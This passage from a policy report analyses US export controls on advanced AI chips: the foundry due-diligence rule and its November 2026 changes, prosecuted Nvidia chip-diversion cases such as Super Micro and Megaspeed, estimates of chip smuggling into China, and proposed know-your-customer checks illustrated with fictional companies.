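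Such a chip would still need a licence wherever 3A090 requires one, because passing the count only removes the presumption. But the chip would have passed the count, which is the rule's main check on these orders.

### Approved and authorised companies

BIS's original list of approved designers included 33 companies. Most were American, such as Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, but a few were from elsewhere, such as Taiwan's MediaTek and the Dutch firm NXP. The list of approved packaging companies had 24, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which are also foundries.

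To join either list, a company applies to the End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from several US agencies. The committee reviews the company's compliance record, its relationships with other companies and its ability to prevent diversion, and considers whether to inspect its premises. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau cannot join, because BIS believes it could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

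BIS created authorised status as a temporary arrangement for designers it had not yet vetted. It is open to designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which contain mostly US allies and partners, as long as neither the designer nor its ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. Designers must also agree to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry passes on to BIS. According to BIS, designers in these places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so the arrangement let most trade continue.

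BIS originally meant to end automatic authorisation on 13 April 2026. A week before, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process the applications. After the deadline, a designer that has applied for approval keeps its authorised status until 180 days after it applied. A firm that applies on the last day would keep that status until the end of June 2027.

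Foundries report to BIS on their authorised customers every quarter. The first report covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and was due a month later. Each report names the designer and lists the products and quantities sold. It also includes a know-your-customer (KYC) form with questions on whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether anyone in the deal is on a US screening list, and whether there are other warning signs, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. If any answer raises a concern, the foundry has to resolve it before going ahead.

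These reports are probably the part of the rule most useful for preventing another case like Sophgo. A little-known designer that suddenly orders hundreds of thousands of large dies would stand out, if BIS staff read the reports. But the reports can arrive months after a shipment, since a foundry that ships dies on 1 February has until 31 May to report them. The requirement also covers only authorised designers, so a foundry that relies on a transistor count does not have to file a report, even if BIS knows nothing about the customer.

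Approved or authorised status also helps designers of genuine AI chips. A licence exception for chip manufacturing lets companies send controlled chips to private firms outside D:5 and Macau for development, production or storage, as long as the recipient has no headquarters or ultimate parent in those places. Since January 2025, the exception has covered chips in 3A090.a only if their designer is approved or authorised. The November 2026 rule left the exception in place, as Morrison Foerster note, so a company such as Nvidia should still be able to send its chips abroad for packaging without a licence for every shipment.

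### What changed in November 2026

The January rule let any designer, including Chinese ones, rely on transistor counts. The November 2026 rule removed that option for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. BIS said the change would give the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced chip factories in third countries.

The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a foundry can no longer rely on its own count or a packaging company's count if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia. The same applies to five countries that the rule singles out for diversion risk: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers can now overcome the presumption only through approved or authorised status. If they have neither,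 the manufacturer must treat the chip as a controlled AI chip.

이 explains the change as an attempt to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chips into pieces below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The H100 calculation above suggests this worry is reasonable. But the new test is much cruder than the old one. A Chinese company's television chip might have three billion transistors, and TSMC could confirm that in minutes, but the count no longer helps the company. The company also can't apply for approved status, because its headquarters are in China.

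The rules affected TSMC immediately. It plans to halt some Chinese jobs at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers get US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. Chinese designers will mostly be limited to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied. The affected products include chips for smartphones, televisions and cars (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026).

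Samsung is exposed both as a foundry and as an approved packaging company. Five other Korean companies are on the packaging list, and 이 reports that small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor counts. A Korean packaging company's attestation no longer counts for this purpose for customers in the affected countries. It still counts for designers elsewhere, so the Korean companies lose only part of the market. How much they lose depends on how many small designers get approval and how quickly.

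### An order from Malaysia

Kelip is an invented company that engineers founded in Malaysia in 2025. It has designed a video-processing chip that is below every limit in 3A090. The chip has no HBM and a single 5-nanometre die of 300 square millimetres, which counts as 45 billion transistors at the density used above. Kelip wants a Taiwanese foundry to make and package the chips and ship them to Malaysia.

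Under the January 2025 rule, the foundry first presumes that Kelip has ordered an AI chip, because 5 nanometres is well below the 16-nanometre threshold. Kelip is not on the approved list, and Malaysia is not one of the places whose designers can be authorised. The foundry can count the transistors, but the chip has 45 billion, which is over the limit and would still be over it in 2029. So Kelip must either apply for approval or have the foundry apply for a licence.

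The January rule made the foundry treat Kelip's chip as an AI chip, but the requirement for a licence to send such a chip to Malaysia came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. In practice, until November 2026, a foundry that failed to overcome the presumption that the chip was controlled had little reason to fear BIS if it shipped the chip to a genuinely Malaysian company.

The November 2026 rule gives Malaysia a licence requirement of its own, so failing to overcome the presumption now has consequences. It also rules out the transistor count, which matters if Kelip redesigns its product:

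| Kelip's order | January 2025 rule, as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One die, 45 billion transistors | Approval or a licence | Approval or a licence |
| Smaller die, 28 billion | Foundry's count is enough | Approval or a licence |
| Two dies of 22.5 billion in one package | Approval or a licence | Approval or a licence |
| Two dies of 22.5 billion, packaged separately | Foundry's count is enough | Approval or a licence |
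| 28 billion, but the ultimate parent is Chinese | Foundry's count is enough | A licence, with no chance of approval |

The last row shows why BIS was unhappy with the old version. A false description could keep an AI chip out of 3A090 if the foundry's count overcame the presumption and nobody realised what the chip was. The licence requirement for AI chips sold to companies with Chinese parents then had no effect.

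The new rule hurts Kelip if it is honest, because the company cannot prove by measurement that its product is harmless. It can apply for approval, since firms with credible plans to design chips are eligible, but it would be asking officials to trust a company with no track record. It might also move its headquarters to Japan and apply from there, but a front company could do the same.

### Ways the checks could fail

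The Sophgo order would probably not get through today. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could be neither approved nor authorised, and since November no transistor count would help it. A front company in a country that BIS trusts is more worrying. Until 31 December 2026, a designer in Taiwan or Germany can be authorised without prior vetting from BIS if it meets the ownership conditions and agrees to the reporting. The foundry has to find out who really owns the designer, and anyone who sets up a front company will have prepared for the obvious questions on a form. After 2026, such a company would have to apply to BIS, but it would have authorised status for 180 days while it waited.

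A front company could also choose a country that is on neither the trusted nor the restricted list, such as the Philippines. Foundries can still use transistor counts for designers there. BIS can respond fairly quickly, because the commerce secretary can add countries to the five that now need licences. That should shorten the time it takes to close a new route once someone has found it.

A false attestation about the size of a single die will fail, because the foundry that made the die can hardly be mistaken about its area. It is easier for a customer to lie about what happens to the die afterwards. The rule adds up all the dies in a package because a customer might combine several small ones, but the total is reliable only if the packaging company reports it honestly. BIS therefore insists on approving packaging companies that are not foundries.

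The total also covers only one package, so two packaged chips on the same circuit board count separately, however closely they work together. Developers already link thousands of separately packaged chips for training, so this is still a workable way to build an AI system. It is worse than putting the chips in one package, because connections across a board are slower than connections inside a package.

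A foundry may rely on an approved designer's own figures, even for a very large chip. This is sensible for Nvidia, which sells AI chips openly under its own name and has much to lose from lying to BIS. The check therefore depends on approving the right companies and noticing when one of them changes. BIS requires approved companies to report material changes promptly and can suspend or remove them, but a concealed change of ownership would be harder to catch.

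Approved lists also favour established companies. When BIS drew up the original lists, one factor it considered was a long history of buying advanced chips, which no start-up can have. BIS expected its April 2026 extension to produce 20 more approved designers, a large addition to a list of 33 but probably a small share of the firms that design chips on these processes. Before November, a small firm could go without approval if its chips were modest, but in the affected countries it now has to apply for approval and wait.

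### The industry's objections

In detailed comments to BIS in March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, accepted the need for export controls but argued that the foundry rule caught many harmless chips. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but most of its objections are about how factories work, a subject the association is well placed to know.

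The largest request was an exemption for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which the association considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. BIS's own account of the rule contains part of the reply: a small die may become part of a bigger product after it leaves the foundry. The association anticipated this and offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or a comparable feature, such as direct connections between dies. With that condition, the proposal looks reasonable to me-

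 at least where the customer lets the foundry check the layout for such connections. It would also matter more now than it did in 2025, because many of the Chinese phone, television and car chips that TSMC is reportedly turning away are probably small enough to qualify.

The association also wanted to exempt prototypes. Several designers often share one silicon wafer to save money, and each gets a few hundred dies to test. The association suggested that any limit BIS set should be 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer for each production run. Six hundred dies is far fewer than the two million or more in the Huawei case, but it could still help a designer perfect an AI chip before having it mass-produced in China. An exemption would therefore be safer for small chips than for large ones. The association made a similar request for chips that a foundry makes only to test its own process,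 which seems to pose little risk.

The association's best point is that the attestation comes too early. When the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it ships the dies. The packaging company cannot inspect a chip it has not yet made, so it can only attest to the plan. The association wanted BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved packaging companies. BIS could instead ask for a provisional statement before shipment and a final count before the packaging company releases the chips. This would add paperwork, but the final count would describe the product the customer receives.

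The association had a weaker case for asking BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count. These transistors do no computing and serve only to keep the manufacturing process even. BIS's formula uses die area and process density, so whether a particular transistor works doesn't affect the result. Excluding the dummies would require examining the design, which the formula is meant to avoid.

Two other requests concern who may attest. The association argued that only a company that packages chips, not one that just tests them, can verify the count. It also asked BIS to extend approval to subsidiaries, arguing that foreign competitors would otherwise take their business. This seems fair for wholly owned subsidiaries, because the parent is responsible for them. Extending approval to every subsidiary would be riskier, because it could include partly owned companies in China.

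### Whether anyone enforces the rule

Critics in Congress complained in 2026 that BIS was not enforcing the foundry rule. The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule partly supports the complaint, because it left the foundry rule with little effect on shipments to countries such as Malaysia. Extending the April deadline also delayed the vetting of authorised designers by more than eight months. Neither fact shows that BIS ignored violations, and foundries had reason to be cautious while TSMC faced a possible billion-dollar penalty.

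The November rule removes the first problem for the five named countries but gives BIS more work. In January 2025, when small designers everywhere could still rely on transistor counts, BIS expected the foundry rule to generate 375 extra licence applications a year. Many small designers in the affected countries will now need a licence or approval, at the same time as authorised designers elsewhere apply before the 31 December deadline. If BIS takes longer than 180 days to decide, a Japanese or Dutch designer will lose its authorised status and have to rely on the transistor counts, which don't help a company with a large chip.

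## How controlled chips reach barred buyers

The dies that ended up in Huawei's processors left TSMC unpackaged. In most other known cases of diversion, an American company sold finished Nvidia chips, usually inside complete servers, to a customer that passed them on to China. Much of the evidence comes from prosecutors. A few defendants have pleaded guilty, but most of the charges have not been tested in court. Estimates of the total volume diverted rely partly on these charges.

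### Hao Global

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. For one shipment, the local news site Covering Katy reports, Hsu inspected the chips in North Carolina, described them in the paperwork as "Computer Servers" and shipped them to Singapore. They then went to Hong Kong without a licence. Commerce Department agents stopped a later shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta.

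The $160 million figure overstates the value of the chips that reached China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of total smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, counts 1,776 of these chips as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. At around $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million. Investigators seized chips worth another $50 million or more, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

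Prosecutors charged two other businessmen in the same operation, one from an IT services company in Virginia and the other from a technology company in New York. In the charging documents, prosecutors accuse both of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

### The Super Micro indictment

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged co-founder and board member Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan office employee Ruei-Tsang Chang, and outside broker Ting-Wei Sun.

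The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. A company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, ordered servers and claimed they were for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them and sent them to China.

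Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, roughly what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026. Prosecutors have not said how much of this reached China in total. They say that at least $510 million did in a few weeks of April and May 2025, and that Company-1 passed on most of what it bought. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the servers reached China.

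Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about the purchases. AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports an allegation that Liaw pressed them to "speed up their compliance review". Prosecutors say that when Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, the defendants had filled a warehouse with dummy servers, which looked like the real ones but did not work. The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. According to the indictment, the real servers were already in China by then.

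Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or how many servers reached China.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, as the company noted on the day of the indictment in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It has since blamed "three rogue individuals" for getting around its checks. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, recalls an earlier export-control violation by the company involving Iran.

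### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that started in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia counted about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is a good reason to investigate, but those chips could have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch says it is possible that none of them went to China.

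On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, for conspiring with Liaw and Chang. Shao, who is a fugitive, allegedly financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the shipments to China. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he is also accused of using his own companies to hide who the servers were for, and that one of those companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar.

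Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, although the indictment describes it as a company that helps divert Nvidia technology. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has procedures for complying with US export controls.

Several parties suspected Megaspeed long before the indictment. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, Super Micro says it stopped dealing with the company in February 2025, and Nvidia put it on a no-sale list that June. In July 2025, according to the indictment, Liaw told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for a new allocation of Nvidia servers and urged him to order 256 quickly. If Shao was buying for Megaspeed through his own companies, as prosecutors allege, a ban that named only Megaspeed would not have stopped him.

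The case has also brought Nvidia under scrutiny. Members of Congress want to know whether its chief executive, Jensen Huang, knowingly helped chips reach China. US officials say Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025, has links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The attorney general has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the affair also gave momentum to three chip measures now in the annual defence bill.

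### Smaller cases

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never taken part in a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). An Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied the chips, and $3.89 million was wired from China to pay for the scheme. Prosecutors say 400 A100s were exported. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s.

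A case in Georgia involves much more money, but no chips moved. In October 2023 a man acting for a Thai company ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company. He signed a certificate that they were not going to China and paid more than $20 million towards the order. The following January he asked the seller to copy two associates into emails about the compliance review. The seller noticed that one of them ran a company based in China, and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chips' manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged* (2026) gives this account of the case against all three men.

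Singapore police charged three men with fraud in February 2025 after an investigation prompted by an anonymous tip. Police accused the men of lying to server makers about who would use the equipment. Epoch AI counts about 15,600 H100s worth $390 million in these cases. It also counts about 1,600 chips for ALX Solutions, a Californian company whose operators US prosecutors charged in August 2025. The prosecutors said ALX shipped chips to Singapore and Malaysia but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China.

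### Estimating the total

These cases show only the smuggling that somebody noticed. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000, Quartz reports.

CNAS estimated how many sellers there were in China and multiplied that by how many chips each sold in a year. The number of sellers was fairly easy to guess from news reports. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Sales per seller were much harder to guess, because some sellers had a few dozen chips and others spoke of orders for thousands.

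Epoch AI reuses many of these inputs, with ranges of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the two low figures gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high figures gives 1.8 million. Values near the middle of each range, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000. The published ranges are narrower because both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but they are still very wide.

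Epoch combined this method with a second one, which starts from known cases. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then scaled it up to include undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If 150,000 of the alleged chips really reached China, for example, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%.

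There is little direct evidence of how often chip smuggling is detected. Epoch based its estimate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The comparisons are reasonable, since chip smugglers also have to deceive auditors, but nobody knows whether the detection rates are similar.

The table gives the results in H100-equivalents, which measure how much 8-bit arithmetic a chip can do compared with an H100. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward. Brackets show 90% intervals.

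| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on CNAS's work, as does the half of Epoch's model that counts sellers.

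Epoch's range may also be too narrow. Its case-based method gives 180,000 to 1.6 million and its seller-based method gives 230,000 to 2.3 million, yet the combined range starts at 290,000, above the low end of both. Averaging the two estimates narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent, but both methods rely on some of the same press investigations.

Epoch's list of alleged cases may count some chips twice. The list, published in April, comes to 282,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate companies with different suppliers, but prosecutors say in the December indictment that some of the Super Micro servers went to China on Megaspeed's behalf. Without Megaspeed's missing chips, the total would be 171,000.

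### Smuggled chips and China's other supplies

Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 from lawful imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of its computing power at the median estimate, a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* quotes a similar range for 2024 from Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who estimated that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's AI training capacity.

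China also bought nearly $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 licence requirement. Epoch estimates that these chips amount to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a third of its median estimate for smuggled chips. But this measure counts only arithmetic performance, so it understates how useful the H20 is for inference.

Demand for smuggled chips seems to have risen after the H20 restriction. The Financial Times found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after Washington tightened the rules, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. They included the B200, Nvidia's top chip at the time. If the Financial Times is right, black-market sales in those three months equaled about one-eighteenth of what China had legally spent on the H20 since its launch.

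Nvidia's sales by country are a poor guide to smuggling. The Economist reports that China's share of the company's revenue fell from about 22% before the controls to 13%, while Singapore's rose to nearly 18%, although Singapore has few end users. Some of those chips may have gone to China, but many companies pay through Singapore for chips that Nvidia delivers elsewhere.

The estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, cites a Reuters source in the chip supply chain who thought hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries in the year after May 2025. BIS says those sales needed licences all along. If the source is right, this route may have supplied about as many chips as smuggling did, without the chips having to enter China.

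### Nvidia's view

Nvidia has consistently played down the scale of smuggling. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The following month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that it was happening. Nvidia also told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because Nvidia services and supports only authorised ones. In December 2026 Huang told Congress that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, though he promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter.

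Without support such as spare parts and software updates, a buyer will get less out of the chips in a large cluster, but Chinese buyers have apparently been willing to pay for black-market chips anyway. Epoch AI puts the prices at up to twice what the manufacturer charges, which would be strange if the chips were of little use.

Nvidia probably knows more than outsiders about where its chips are, since it counts equipment at some customers' sites. But it also has reasons not to find too much diversion. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens to a chip after a distributor or reseller sells it, unless they know or have reason to know that the reseller means to divert it. A company that publicly acknowledged that diversion was common would therefore find it harder to explain why it had not checked its own orders more closely.

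### Where the chain breaks, and what was visible

In nearly all these cases, an intermediary buys the chips from a genuine American supplier and gives a false account of who will use them. The chips then pass through Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Taiwan, often with the help of a logistics company. The large number of resellers makes this easier. Drawing on Grunewald's earlier *How Banned AI Chips End Up in China*, Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describe a much larger network of small resellers around the world.

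The last link is the easiest, because selling chips under US export controls is not illegal in China. Sellers can advertise, so journalists were able to count them. Some buyers are fairly open too. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutions that had probably acquired restricted Nvidia chips directly.

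Most of the warning signs appeared before the chips left the supplier or its first customer. Company-1 was buying more servers than it could store or use, according to the indictment, and a Super Micro executive was allegedly telling compliance staff to hurry. Janford Realtor was a property company buying AI chips. ALX's money came from companies other than those receiving its shipments. In Georgia, the seller could see the Chinese connection in a list of email addresses.

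These signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. Many honest cloud companies are young, grow fast and order more servers than they can install at once, so a rule that blocked every company showing these signs would stop a lot of lawful trade. The known cases are also a biased sample. Investigators may have caught these people because they were careless, in which case more competent smugglers would leave fewer signs.

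Each party also had only part of the information. A bank might see a payment from China without knowing what it was for, while the supplier saw an order from Thailand without knowing who was paying. A landlord could have told either of them that the customer's warehouse was too small.

A supplier that noticed the problem could stop only its own sale. About two months after the Georgia order ran into trouble, the same man returned to the seller on behalf of a different Thai company, signed another certificate and asked for 500 more servers. That order also failed, but prosecutors did not charge him until March 2026, so he had almost two years to find a less careful supplier.

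## Checking distributors, resellers and hidden owners

The seller in the Georgia case dealt with people who claimed to speak for the final user. Many suppliers of Nvidia chips don't have even that contact, because they sell through intermediaries.

### From Nvidia to the final buyer

Large customers can buy directly from Nvidia or from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Others go through distributors. Avellar and Grunewald explain that distributors rarely sell to end customers and work through resellers instead. A reseller may sell to another reseller, so Nvidia can be three or four sales away from the company that uses the chips.

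US export law applies to all of those sales, including sales between two foreign companies. A Malaysian reseller that sends an H200 server to China without a licence is as liable as a Texan one. BIS can fine the reseller on its own authority, but the Justice Department has to indict the owner and persuade another country to extradite them before it can put them on trial. A fine does little to deter a small company that has no American assets and whose owner can register a new company. Nvidia and the server builders have far more to lose and are easier to punish, but they tend to know the least about the final buyer, and they are not liable for a reseller's diversion unless they had reason to know of it.

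Whether a supplier had reason to know depends largely on red flags. BIS's examples include a customer with little business background, a customer who turns down routine installation and maintenance, and a product that doesn't fit the customer's line of business. BIS added eight more red flags in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. BIS's general guidance lets an exporter rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag, in which case the exporter has to ask questions.

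BIS also forbids "self-blinding", which means shutting out information that would otherwise reach the company, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they plan to use the product. But the ban doesn't require a company to organise its sales so that it learns more. Selling through distributors is a normal way to do business, even though the supplier then learns little about the final buyer.

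Careful checking also carries some legal risk for the seller, because asking more questions turns up more red flags, and any that it fails to resolve could later count as reason to know of a violation. A seller concerned only with liability might therefore ask as little as the law allows. This is a good argument for requiring thorough checks, at least for large orders.

The November 2026 rule partly addresses this. As part of the new remote-access control, BIS requires chip exporters, foundries and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" and find out whether anyone in Country Group D:5 or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies.

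### A thorough check, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald find that most exporters' know-your-customer checks consist mainly of collecting documents. They propose a fuller check for high-risk orders.

Lanta Compute, a fictional cloud company in Thailand, asks a reseller in Singapore for 256 servers with eight H200s each, or 2,048 chips. At around $300,000 a server, the order is worth about $77 million.

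The reseller collects Lanta's registration number, address and accounts, the names of its directors and shareholders, the chips' planned location and use, and a signed statement that the use is not military. Lanta is two years old and says it will rent computing power to Thai companies from a data hall outside Bangkok.

A company's **beneficial owners** are the people who ultimately own or control it, whatever names are on the share register. Lanta's Thai director holds 51% of the shares. A company in the British Virgin Islands holds the other 49%, and no public register names its shareholders. The reseller asks who they are and learns that those shareholders own an electronics trading firm in Hong Kong.

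**Screening.** The reseller searches for all these names on the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists and three other BIS lists, which cover people who have lost their export privileges, companies BIS could not verify and military end users. It finds no matches, but this is only weak evidence that the buyer is legitimate, because a smuggler would set up a front company with a clean record. Commercial screening platforms can also search for links between companies, but they miss connections that are not in their data.

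Lanta's order looks too large for its business. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, or about 13 with cooling, so the 256 servers Lanta ordered need 3.3 megawatts. Its lease provides one megawatt, enough for 77 servers, which leaves the other 179 without power. Lanta's annual revenue is also only $4 million, and the deposit came from the Hong Kong firm.

There may be an innocent explanation, such as a shareholder financing a young company that is building a second hall. The reseller can ask for the second lease, the agreement with the power company and the loan contract. It can also offer to deliver 77 servers now and the rest when the new hall has electricity. An honest buyer would lose little by waiting, since the remaining servers would otherwise sit in boxes, but the delay would cause serious problems for a buyer who had promised those servers to a customer in China.

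**Attestation.** The reseller files a standard form with BIS, confirming that it screened the customer, verified the owners and resolved any red flags. Avellar and Grunewald suggest filing the forms through an online platform, which BIS would have to build. The form would also help prosecutors, because it is easier to prove that a seller made a false statement about a check than to prove what it knew about a shipment to China.

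Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced customer checks as moderately effective and the comparison with the customer's business as having low effectiveness on its own. These ratings are judgements, not test results, but the Lanta example suggests they are about right. The reseller caught the mismatch because Lanta had rented too small a hall. Renting a hall big enough for all 256 servers for six months would cost about $4 million, or 5% of the value of the order, at a plausible data-centre price of $200 per kilowatt a month. A well-funded smuggler could afford that, although many landlords would insist on a longer lease.

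### Audits and automatic matching

The reseller wants to make the sale, so someone else should sometimes check its work. Avellar and Grunewald propose that an independent auditor confirm that the seller did its checks properly and did not deliberately avoid learning about problems. BIS would first need a system to accredit these auditors.

The duty to file a report would apply to any customer that bought more than a set number of restricted chips within 12 months. Avellar and Grunewald leave the number open, and choosing it would be difficult. If it were 100, someone could set up 20 companies, have each buy 99 chips and get nearly 2,000 without a report. To catch this, BIS would have to add up purchases by beneficial owner as well as by company name, which is possible only if the ownership information is correct.

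BIS's platform would also compare the reports with export licences and shipment records. Suppose the reseller ships Lanta 77 servers, and a second supplier ships it the missing 179 in the same month. Each order might look reasonable by itself. By combining the two, the platform would flag that Lanta had bought more than three times what its hall could power, and that the second supplier had filed no customer check. The Georgia seller had no way to warn other suppliers, a problem that a shared system like this would largely solve.

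The weak point is the shipment data, because exporters file electronic records for goods that leave the United States, but a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Thailand usually generates no such filing. The system would also depend on sellers to report the customers that cross the threshold, and a dishonest seller would leave them out. Matching can expose the omission when there is a licence or a US shipment record, but foreign resales may have neither.

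### Three ownership tests

Lanta's 49% shareholder raises the question of how much Chinese ownership is too much. BIS has answered this in different ways.

The oldest approach is to name companies on the Entity List. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms on 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to deal with any of the seven, which BIS will probably refuse. Anyone can easily look up a listed firm, including foreign officials. Malaysia promptly told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host the seven firms or lease them capacity, according to *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026). But the listing came about two years after the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, and registering a new company takes much less time.

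The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, was meant to solve this problem. It extends the restrictions on listed parties to any company in which their combined direct and indirect stakes total 50% or more. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a buyer, the rule covers the buyer. The listed company's economic share of the buyer is only 30%, but the holding company is itself restricted, so its whole stake counts.

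BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between Washington and Beijing. BIS has not yet acted on the public comments it received, and if it does nothing by 10 January, the rule will return as first written. Companies have to decide whether to pay for ownership research they may not need in a few weeks.

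The test that matters most for AI chips is where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. This test also covers Chinese companies that nobody has listed. The table shows what each test would require for the sale of an H200 server to a company in Japan:

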